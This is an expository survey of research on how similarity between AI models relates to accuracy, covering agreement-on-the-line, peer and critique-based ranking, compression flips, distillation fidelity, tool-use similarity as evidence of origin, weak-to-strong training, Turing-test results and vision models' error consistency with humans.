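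Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted the accuracy of many neural networks on ordinary test images against their accuracy on shifted images. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line, as earlier researchers had found. Baek and colleagues then plotted the agreement between pairs of networks on ordinary images against their agreement on shifted images. These points also lay close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy.

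The match makes it possible to estimate accuracy without labels for the shifted images. Someone fits the line to the agreements, then uses it to convert each network's known accuracy on ordinary images into an estimate for shifted ones. The lines are straight on a probit scale, which replaces a share with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it:

probit(shifted accuracy) = slope × probit(ordinary accuracy) + intercept

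For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the agreement line for images with added fog had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network that is right on 90% of ordinary images has a probit of 1.28. The formula converts this to a probit of about 0.88 on the foggy images, or an estimated accuracy of 81%. The line through the networks' true accuracies gives 80%.

On the datasets where the lines appeared, the method's average error was at most two percentage points, but the two lines don't always match so closely. For a network with 90% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line gives 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the same test, while the accuracy line gives 76%.

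Some datasets showed no clear linear relationship. For images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in the networks' accuracy on the shifted data and 23% of the variation in their agreement. The poor fit for agreement was therefore a sign that the method would be unreliable. Pictures from wildlife cameras had the same problem to a lesser degree.

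When the method works, agreement shows how much accuracy falls on the new data. The ranking of the networks still comes from an answer key, because an upward-sloping line keeps them in the order they had on the labelled test.

Baek and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the two lines to match. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied a simple kind of network mathematically and found that a line for disagreement may or may not appear, depending partly on whether the two networks share their training data or their random starting weights. Even when the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope, their intercepts can differ, which would make the estimates for all networks too high or too low.

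Shared errors cause a more specific failure in models that start from the same pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined models that had received only light further training on a task. If two such models differed only in the order or selection of their training examples, they kept agreeing on shifted data even as both became less accurate. Estimates based on their agreement therefore understated the drop in accuracy. Giving each model a different random final layer made their errors different enough for the method to work. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the average error of the estimates from about 36% of the true accuracy to 15%.

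The method also worked for a mix of language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families after they had trained on the same task. On four shifted sets of reading-comprehension questions, the estimates were off by 1.6% to 6.6% on average. The method was not reliable for pretrained models without that extra training, a serious limitation because people often use language models this way.

Later tests on a wider range of data were less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting performance without labels, including this one, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur or noise, which earlier studies had often used, but they generally failed on natural changes in the data.

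### Letting models rank each other

Most attempts to rank language models without labels rely on the models evaluating each other. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model answers the same questions and then ranks a shuffled, unnamed set of all the answers, including its own. This replaces the single judge of the previous section with a panel, but the ranking can still be distorted by mistakes that all the judges share.

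Peer scores can still track accuracy when the models differ widely. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 AI agents score each other and compared the scores with answer keys. Peer scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Agents' scores for their own answers had a correlation of only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, so the main ranking left them out. *Agents-as-Peers* warns that agents can agree with each other and still be wrong, and that familiarity with these well-known tests may have made the correlations higher than they would be on new tasks.

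Peer prediction, a more indirect approach, generally rewards an answer for helping to predict what other participants will say, instead of asking them whether they like it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tried this with three sizes of Llama 3.1 and, as the expert, a Mistral model about the size of the smallest Llama. Across 85 subjects, larger Llama models received higher scores on average. This is a fairly easy test, since the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. An answer can also help to predict others' answers because it contains a mistake that they share.

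### Ranking by mutual critique

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aims to compare models on problems that people can no longer write or mark reliably. Models look for specific errors in each other's work. A person who can't check a long proof may still be able to check whether one step fails, so an answer counts as correct unless a critic shows convincingly that it isn't.

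They tested this with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote one question and a solution in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models looked for faults in the solution. One upheld objection disqualified the question, but the model that wrote it had up to five attempts to produce a valid one. The other models then answered the questions that remained. The model that wrote each question either accepted an answer or alleged a specific error in it. The two models could debate the allegation, and the six uninvolved models judged it. If the six judges weren't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided.

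The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strengths from wins and losses:

probability that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − difficulty))

An answer has a 50% chance of surviving if the model's strength equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if the strength is one unit higher. Each question's difficulty also comes from the results, so nobody has to label it in advance.

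The models' estimated strengths had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores in three mathematics competitions, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of this correlation comes from the choice of models. Four of them scored between 82% and 98% in the competitions, and the other four scored below 28%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would average a rank correlation of 0.76. The competitions also can't show whether the method orders the best models correctly, because three of the top four scored between 94.9% and 95.8% in one competition, with margins of error of about four points.

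The design has several defences against shared mistakes. If an author and an answering model make the same mistake, the author will probably accept the wrong answer. But the author's own solution also contains that mistake and had to withstand criticism from every other model. The design also excludes both models from judging, so neither can rule on its own work.

A mistake that all the models share would still get through, because people step in only when the judges disagree. People settled only 44 disputes about answers in the 1,897 contests used for the ranking. Replacing them with any of the eight models, even GPT-3.5, left the ranking almost unchanged, but with so few human decisions this is a weak test of whether models can do the job.

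Marro and colleagues also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to check the results. It agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, although the models' accuracy in answering questions ranged from 16% to 99%. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques. This supports the idea that criticizing is easier than answering. However, the figures appear to cover only critiques that alleged an error, so they don't show how many errors the critics missed.

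In another check, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question for contradictions, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. It found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs, and in at most 0.4% of pairs from any two of the four strongest models. This check also misses shared mistakes, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other. GPT-5.4 judged at least 97% of the strongest models' answers correct, which suggests they made few mistakes of any kind, unless GPT-5.4 shares those mistakes. Marro and colleagues propose running the same questions again as stronger critics become available, which could expose errors that every model in the first round missed.

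## Models made from other models: compression and distillation

Developers often make a new model from an existing one. In compression, they shrink a trained model so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. They aim to keep the small model similar to the original because users want it to behave like the large one. In distillation, they train a new model, called the student, on the outputs of an existing model, called the teacher. They usually want the student to do its task well, and similarity to the teacher is only a means to that.

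### Flips

The most common kind of compression is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. Pruning removes some of the numbers, or whole layers. Developers usually test the result on a few benchmarks, and if accuracy has hardly changed, they assume the compressed model can replace the original.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this test can miss most of what has changed. They counted flips, the share of questions on which an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The compressed model gets five of those 70 wrong and five of the other 30 right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 10% of its answers have flipped. In general:

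change in accuracy = gains − losses

flips = gains + losses

The flip rate is therefore 1 minus correctness agreement. Like correctness agreement, it limits how far apart the two models' accuracies can be but doesn't show which model is more accurate. Accuracy can stay the same with anywhere from no flips to 60% flips (30 losses and 30 gains per 100 questions). You can calculate the gains and losses from the flip rate and the change in accuracy. For example, 10% flips and a two-point fall in accuracy mean four gains and six losses.

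Dutta and colleagues call accuracy a capability metric because it measures how well a model does a task. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is another. Flips and KL divergence are distance metrics, which measure how much a compressed model differs from the original. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of metric for any compressed model.

In the main comparison, six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most about two points across seven benchmarks, but five of them still produced many flips, up to 13.6%. Harder tests had more flips: one 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the count on MMLU by 43%. Flips and KL divergence ranked the compressed models almost identically on MMLU,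 with a rank correlation of 0.98.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Compression corrects almost as many wrong answers as it introduces. This is surprising because, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

This happens because wrong answers are less stable than right ones. When Llama-2 70B was right on MMLU, its probabilities for the best and second-best options differed by 0.76 on average. When it was wrong, they differed by 0.43, so a small disturbance could more easily swap them. A 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

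Suppose a model with 60% accuracy changes at these rates. It loses 3.0 points from right answers that become wrong (5.0% of 60), and its wrong answers change on 5.3% of the test (13.2% of 40). If half of those changed answers become right, it gains 2.6 points, so its accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. If the model chose at random among the remaining options, a third of the changed answers would become right, but Dutta and colleagues found that the share is usually higher, because those options are not equally likely.

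Compression that changes more answers upsets this balance. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, changed 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong answers that the model Yi-34B gave on MMLU. At those rates, any model that starts above about 60% accuracy must get worse, even if every changed wrong answer becomes right.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips are a sign of damage that benchmarks miss. They had GPT-4 grade replies to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. The original Llama-2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But three of the six quantized versions of the smaller Llama-2 13B scored higher than their original, by up to 0.35, which they attribute to noise in the grading. The same noise could explain part of the 70B model's decline. Even the method that caused almost no flips lowered the 70B model's score by 0.2, and if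 the original scored high by chance, all six versions would look worse by comparison.

### How divergence turns into changed answers

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio counts a flip whenever the most probable next token changes, regardless of whether the answer becomes right or wrong.

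The share of tokens that flipped was close to the total variation between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Total variation does not predict whether a single token flips. If one model gives two answers 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, the top answer changes even though total variation is only 0.02. If the probabilities are 99% and 1% in one model and 51% and 49% in the other, total variation is 0.48 but the top answer stays the same. Averaged over many tokens, however, total variation predicts the flip rate well. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a total variation of 0.05 means about 5% of tokens flipped.

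Flips rise roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so a model with four times the divergence has about twice as many flips. Felicio found this pattern in copies made by nine unrelated methods. It happens because a small disturbance changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but changes KL divergence in proportion to its square. Improvements therefore look larger in KL divergence than in flips. In one family of models trained to tolerate quantization, the divergence was 29% to 57% of its usual level, but the flip rate was 55% to 77% of its usual level.

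The number of flips for a given KL divergence also varied fourfold between models and texts, mainly because KL divergence is an average over tokens. Suppose one text has a KL divergence of 0.04 at every token, while another has 0.16 at a quarter of its tokens and zero at the rest. Both average 0.04, but the square root averages 0.2 in the first text and 0.1 in the second, so the second should have about half as many flips.

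Comparing KL figures from different reports can therefore mislead. Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both figures came from the same original model and text, KL divergence put 0.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. When the models and texts differed, KL divergence got 10.8% wrong and total variation got 1.3% wrong.

Even a perfect count of changed tokens would not show how the changes affect performance. Felicio pruned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, by two methods that produced the same KL divergence on school mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

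### Why an improvement counts as distance

A change from wrong to right counts as a flip, just as a change from right to wrong does. This would be a flaw in a measure of quality, but it makes sense when measuring whether one model can replace another. A company may have written its instructions around the original model's habits, or checked the original's answers before releasing a product. If an answer changes, the company can no longer rely on that work for the new model, even if the new answer is better.

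The gains are also weak evidence of greater ability. Ordinary quantization gives a model no new information about which answers are right. It changes some of the model's close decisions, and some of those changes happen to be correct. On another set of questions, the same model might lose more correct answers than it gains.

In speculative decoding, agreement is useful in itself. A small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than the large model writing them one by one. In the simplest version, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it would have chosen the same one, so it rejects a different token even when that token is better. In Felicio's tests with real serving software, total variation predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. It did not always identify the fastest draft model, because speed also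 depends on how long each draft takes to produce.

Someone who only wants right answers has less reason to care about a model's distance from the original model. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the intended use.

### Fidelity and accuracy in distillation

A student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which carry more information than the top answer alone. Fidelity is how closely the student reproduces the teacher's outputs, and researchers often measure it by agreement. People tend to assume that a student with higher fidelity has learned more and will do better.

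In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used it to teach a student of the same design. As they gave the student more computer-generated images labelled by the teacher, its agreement with the teacher on test images rose, but its accuracy fell. The student was more accurate than its teacher when it had little extra data, and it lost this lead as it came to match the teacher more closely.

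When the teacher was a group of three such networks that pooled their predictions, the student's fidelity and accuracy rose together because the group was considerably more accurate than the student.

Both results follow from the earlier limit on the gap between two systems' accuracies. If the teacher is 75% accurate, the student's accuracy is between 55% and 95% at 80% agreement, and between 70% and 80% at 95% agreement. More fidelity therefore forces the student's accuracy towards the teacher's, whether that means raising or lowering it, and a perfect copy is exactly as accurate as its teacher.

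Perfectly imitating a teacher model improves a student model's accuracy only if the teacher is right more often than the student on the questions where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 questions. If the teacher is right on ten of these and the student on four, perfect imitation would raise the student's accuracy by six points. If the teacher is right on six and the student on eight, imitation would lower the student's accuracy by two points.

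Even with a better teacher, a student's fidelity and accuracy don't always rise together. Stanton and colleagues used groups of networks as teachers and trained them on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students that learned from the same half were more accurate than students that learned from the other half, but agreed less with their teachers. The highest agreement was only about 85%, so students could still differ from their teachers in ways that raised or lowered their accuracy.

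Low fidelity was mostly a failure of training. In one test, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 79% of the training images after a normal training run and 83% after a run about 17 times as long. Agreement reached nearly 100% when Stanton and colleagues set the student's starting internal numbers more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, so the student was able to copy the teacher even though ordinary training didn't achieve this.

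High fidelity can still have other benefits. Among students trained to imitate groups of networks, the one with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate, but its confidence always matched its accuracy most closely.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a link between fidelity and performance in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On six mathematics tests, the correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. On eight common-sense tests, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. They also used BLEU to measure how similar the students' written reasoning was to the teachers' on the mathematics tests. The correlation between this similarity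 and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01.

The teachers still helped. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's mathematics performance by 10.4% over ordinary training, though it raised the 7-billion-parameter student's by only 0.2%. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's outputs, one student's score fell from 56% to 6%. The students needed the teacher's information, but those that matched its answers most closely did not perform best.

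Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, published five months later. They gave students only part of their teachers' training data. For each distilled student, they trained a twin of the same design on the same examples, using the correct labels instead of the teacher's outputs. They measured how much more accurate the distilled student was than its twin, and how much more it agreed with the teacher than the twin did. The two differences had a strong positive correlation.

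The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast. On CIFAR-100, a student that learned from labels on 10% of the data was 35% accurate, while an otherwise identical student trained by distillation was 61% accurate. With all the data, the figures were 74% and 77%. When a student has few examples and its teacher has seen ten times as many, the student can learn much from the teacher, and most disagreements between them are the student's mistakes. The language models that Ramesh and colleagues used had already learned from huge amounts of text, so when they disagreed with a teacher, their own answers were more likely to be good.

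The two studies also make different comparisons. Lanzillotta and colleagues subtracted the twin's results to remove what the student would have learned without a teacher. Ramesh and colleagues used each student's raw agreement and combined students of different sizes, and size can affect both agreement and performance. The first study also mostly concerns images and the second text. Lanzillotta and colleagues suspect that distillation works differently in language models, because the internal features of their distilled language models often resembled the teacher's less than the twins' did.

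A student that becomes more accurate will also agree more with a good teacher, so the strong correlation doesn't prove that fidelity causes the gain. If the CIFAR-100 teacher was about 74% accurate and all errors were unrelated, the rise in accuracy from 35% to 61% would by itself raise agreement from about 26% to 45%. Similarly, Stanton and colleagues had found that students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. The correlation also covers many dataset sizes, so it may be of little use for judging which of two students trained on the same amount of data is better.

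### Copying style without knowledge

A student can also copy the wrong part of a teacher's behaviour. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training their own imitations, the largest based on Meta's LLaMA 13B.

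In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitations' style was also close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, on a second try, 83%. GPT-4 rated 57% of the original LLaMA's replies as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% for both that imitation and ChatGPT.

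The imitations' factual accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20% before the training and 15% after it, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. The imitations also did not improve on tests of general knowledge and programming. This is a case of causal Goodhart, because the training made the models resemble ChatGPT more without making them more knowledgeable. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors in a fluent, confident reply.

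Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised LLaMA 13B's score to 27%, closing seven of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of the gain may have come from learning to give short answers, since the test required an exact match. Likewise, chat training may have lowered scores partly by encouraging long replies.

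Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a stronger starting model helped far more than additional imitation data, but they tried only simple methods and fairly small amounts of data. In one newer distillation method, the student writes its own text and the teacher corrects it, so the student learns from the kinds of mistakes it makes. Ramesh and colleagues found that this method improved how well students followed instructions, while copying the teacher's complete texts did not.

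Cui and Pei (2026) report in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that distilled students now often match or beat their teachers on benchmarks. A student's answers can still differ from its teacher's in ways that accuracy doesn't show. A student trained on only one teacher response per question tends to give a narrower range of answers than the teacher, while students trained separately still differ from one another. Cui and Pei suggest averaging several teacher responses, which reduces the noise in proportion to the number of responses.

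### Similarity as evidence of origin

Similarity can also suggest that one model learned from another. Agreement on right answers is weak evidence of this, because capable models often agree on them anyway. Shared quirks are much stronger evidence, because unrelated models are less likely to have them in common. Suppose 90% of unrelated models would take a certain step in a task. If two models both take it, the odds that they are related rise by a factor of at most about 1.1 (1 / 0.9). If only 5% of unrelated models would take the step, the factor can be as high as 20.

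In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI agents that use software tools. They tested 18 models from eight companies on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and compared each model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task, they treated a tool as required if every successful model used it, and as optional if only some did. To cancel a flight, for example, every model has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first.

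One part of the score is the share of optional tools that both models used or both skipped. The other parts compare habits, such as checking a record after changing it, and how models pass results from one tool to the next. A judge model separately rated the similarity of the models' wording from 1 to 5.

| Model | Similarity in tool use | Similarity in wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.0% | 3.85 |
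| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 2.70 |

Kimi-K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was the closest model to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from outside Anthropic on both measures. It even made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.1 did. GPT-5 was less similar than GPT-4.1, an older and generally weaker model from the same company, so reading the table as a ranking of quality would put those two models in the wrong order.

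Yang and colleagues used task success to separate required tools from optional ones and to group the tasks, but did not include it in the similarity scores. The grouped results show why success and similarity should be kept separate. On tasks that both models in a pair completed, Kimi-K2 made the same optional choices as Claude 66% of the time, while GPT-5 did so only 20% of the time. On tasks that Kimi-K2 and Claude both failed, they still passed results between tools in very similar ways, with a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1.

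Excluding the required tools makes the measure better at detecting origin but a worse clue to performance, because it discards the steps most closely tied to success. Counting all tools raised the scores of three models from other companies by an average of 12 points but left Claude Opus 4.1's score unchanged, so the gap between related and unrelated models shrank.

The best test of the method used a student model whose teacher was known. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 task records from Claude. Its similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a standard measure that did not exclude the required tools, similarity to both models rose by about the same amount, so the student would have appeared to have learned from DeepSeek-R1 too.

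The evidence about Kimi-K2 is suggestive at most because it covers only one student and one teacher. Models can share habits because they learned from the same public text or because their developers gave them similar instructions. The scores also depend on the tasks. DeepSeek-R1's similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78.6% in the main comparison and 81.1% on a sample of 50 tasks, a difference as large as the gap between Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.6. On tasks where both models in a pair failed, Kimi-K2's optional choices matched GPT-5's slightly more often than Claude's.

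### Learning from a supervisor that differs

In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task acts as the teacher, labeling examples to train a larger, more capable model. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The large model often becomes more accurate than its teacher, which would be impossible if it copied the teacher perfectly.

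Goel and colleagues tested whether the gain depends on how similar the two models are. They paired four small models with three larger ones, measured each pair's similarity with CAPA, and then trained the large models on the small models' labels for 15 language tasks. The small models, which had already trained on the correct answers, averaged 79.2% accuracy. The large models rose from an average of 75.1% to 82.5%.

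Student models gained more when they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which means similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. As with their study of judge models, the correlation does not establish that the differences caused the gains.

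There is a simple reason to expect it, though. Suppose the student is right on 75 of 100 questions and the supervisor on 79. If the supervisor is right on all of the student's 75, it can teach the student only four new answers. If it is right on only 60 of them, it can teach 19, and the student could reach 94 by keeping all its own correct answers. But the supervisor gives wrong labels on the other 15, so the student has to learn the new answers without adopting those errors. The training method encouraged this by giving weight to the student's own confident predictions.

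Goel and colleagues checked where the improvement came from by also training the large models on correct labels, for comparison. The large models trained by the small supervisors correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisors had got right and the label-trained models had got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisors. Luck may account for part of it, because a second model trained on correct labels would probably also answer some of the questions the first one got wrong.

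## Resemblance to humans and skill

For most of the history of AI, people were the best available example of how to see, hold a conversation or play a strategy game well. Programs were so much worse that most of their differences from people were failures, so a program that became more like a person usually became better. As with machine translation, resemblance stops being a good measure of skill as systems approach or pass human performance, because more of the differences are then corrections of human mistakes.

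People also make mistakes, and they don't all make the same ones. A system can resemble people by being right where they are right, which takes skill, but it can also do so by copying their mistakes or manner.

### The imitation game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed an imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Turing argued that the machine would have to imitate people in almost any field of human endeavour, so passing seemed to require broad ability.

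In trials first reported in 2025, the same model passed or failed a Turing test depending on its instructions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute games with students and online workers as interrogators. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human and, in some games, to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators took the model for the human in 73% of games with this persona and 36% without it, although its knowledge was the same in both cases.

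Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be human in 23% of its games, and GPT-4o without a persona in 21%. GPT-4o is far more capable, but some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they were usually right, so knowing more can count against a witness. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

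A higher win rate doesn't always mean a closer resemblance to humans. A perfect copy of a person would win about half its games. GPT-4.5 won more than that, and Jones and Bergen explain that it fitted interrogators' expectations of people better than the real people did.

Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona undermines the result, because every AI system needs some instructions. Passing as a person is also a real capability, which a fraudster could use. In a later trial, GPT-5 won 59% of 15-minute games with the same persona, so the short time limit in the earlier trial doesn't explain the result. But a win rate measures how well a model passes as a person, and is little evidence of how well it does anything else.

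### Accuracy and human errors in 45 vision models

Image recognition allows a more exact comparison, because each picture has a right answer and researchers can record which pictures people get wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* used 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears, bicycles and chairs, which hide the objects' colour, texture and inner detail. The viewer chooses one of 16 names for each silhouette. In an earlier study, ten people chose the right name 71.9% of the time on average.

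Each model received a score for accuracy and one for error consistency (κ), the chance-corrected agreement described earlier, which here measures whether a model fails on the same silhouettes as people. If eight of the ten people recognised a bicycle, a model's agreement with them on that picture was 0.8 if it also recognised the bicycle and 0.2 if it didn't. The average κ between pairs of people, 0.489, serves as the human level, though individual pairs varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81.

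Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people. Thirty of those 34 had a κ below the human level, with a median of about 0.38. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower κ, compared with the 50% expected if accuracy and κ were unrelated. The rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (average) | 71.9% | 0.489 |
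| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Accuracy and κ are correlated mostly among the weaker models. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.6 for the 11 models that were less accurate than people and about 0.06 for the 34 that were more accurate. The second group covers a narrower range of accuracies, which tends to weaken a correlation, but the pattern is what one would expect if resemblance to humans indicates skill only up to the human level.

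The models differ in how often they give the most common human answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that answer on 81.2% of silhouettes and was correct on 77.5%, so it shared three more human mistakes than it corrected. SigLIP gave the most common human answer on only 75.0%, and it corrected seven more human mistakes than it shared.

Four models were more accurate than people and also reached the human level of κ: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. This is possible because a model that fails only on the silhouettes that people find hardest will be more accurate than people and still have a similar pattern of errors. However, the highest possible κ falls as a model's accuracy rises further above its reference's. A model that is right 85% of the time can have a κ of at most about 0.62 with one person of average accuracy.

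The exact positions of the models are uncertain because there were only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 items that Klein and colleagues recommend. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy lead of almost four points over Opus 4.6, for example, comes from three pictures. But the broad finding doesn't depend on any single model, since 30 of 34 fell on the same side of the human level.

### Becoming more human by seeing less

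A model can also become more similar to people while becoming less accurate. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred distorted images before a model classified them, without retraining the model. People had seen each image for a fifth of a second. The blur lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and raised its κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37. The average κ between people was 0.43.

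Wolff and colleagues think this works because people can't take in fine detail in such a short glimpse. Blurring removes roughly the detail that people miss, so the model has to rely on the same coarse shapes.

Their result also changes the explanation of an earlier record. Other researchers had adapted Imagen, an image generator, to classify pictures. It reached a κ of 0.31, and they suggested that learning to generate images had made it more human. But Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures in the same way for their own model, which doesn't generate images, its κ rose to 0.35.

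They also calculated the highest κ that any model could have on this test. It is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and the highest possible κ falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Beyond this mathematical limit, Wolff and colleagues expect skill to conflict with resemblance to humans, because a machine that sees better than people must be using features that people don't use.

Other studies suggest that the relationship depends on the task. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors on distorted images were more like other people's than like those of almost any model. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) measured how sensitive 25 image generators were to things that look wrong in a picture. Generators more sensitive to faulty cast shadows also matched human ratings more closely (correlation 0.81). The correlations for the direction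 of light (0.05) and surface reflections (−0.37) were not clearly different from zero.

### Predicting expert moves and winning at Go

The result of a board game measures skill regardless of how people play. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design that had learned to predict moves in human games.

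The human-trained network's first choice was the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was much stronger, and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Ranking the two by their resemblance to professionals would have put the weaker player first.

Resemblance was still a sign of progress for part of the training. The self-taught network began with random moves, which very rarely match those of professionals, and it played much better by the time it matched 49.0% of professionals' moves. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, was stronger still and matched 51.3%. Ranking networks by resemblance fails when one of them learned by imitation, because that network gained resemblance without gaining as much strength.

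Where AlphaGo Zero played differently from professionals, it was sometimes using new ideas. After 47 hours of training, it most favoured a corner sequence that professionals often play, but it later preferred a variation of its own. Not every difference was an improvement, because a Go position can have several equally good moves.

The self-taught network was worse at predicting which moves professionals would choose but better at predicting who would win their games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

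### How an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

A system trained only to imitate people can do better than they do. Silver and colleagues wrote that data from human experts may impose a ceiling on performance, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chess model can play better than every player it learned from.

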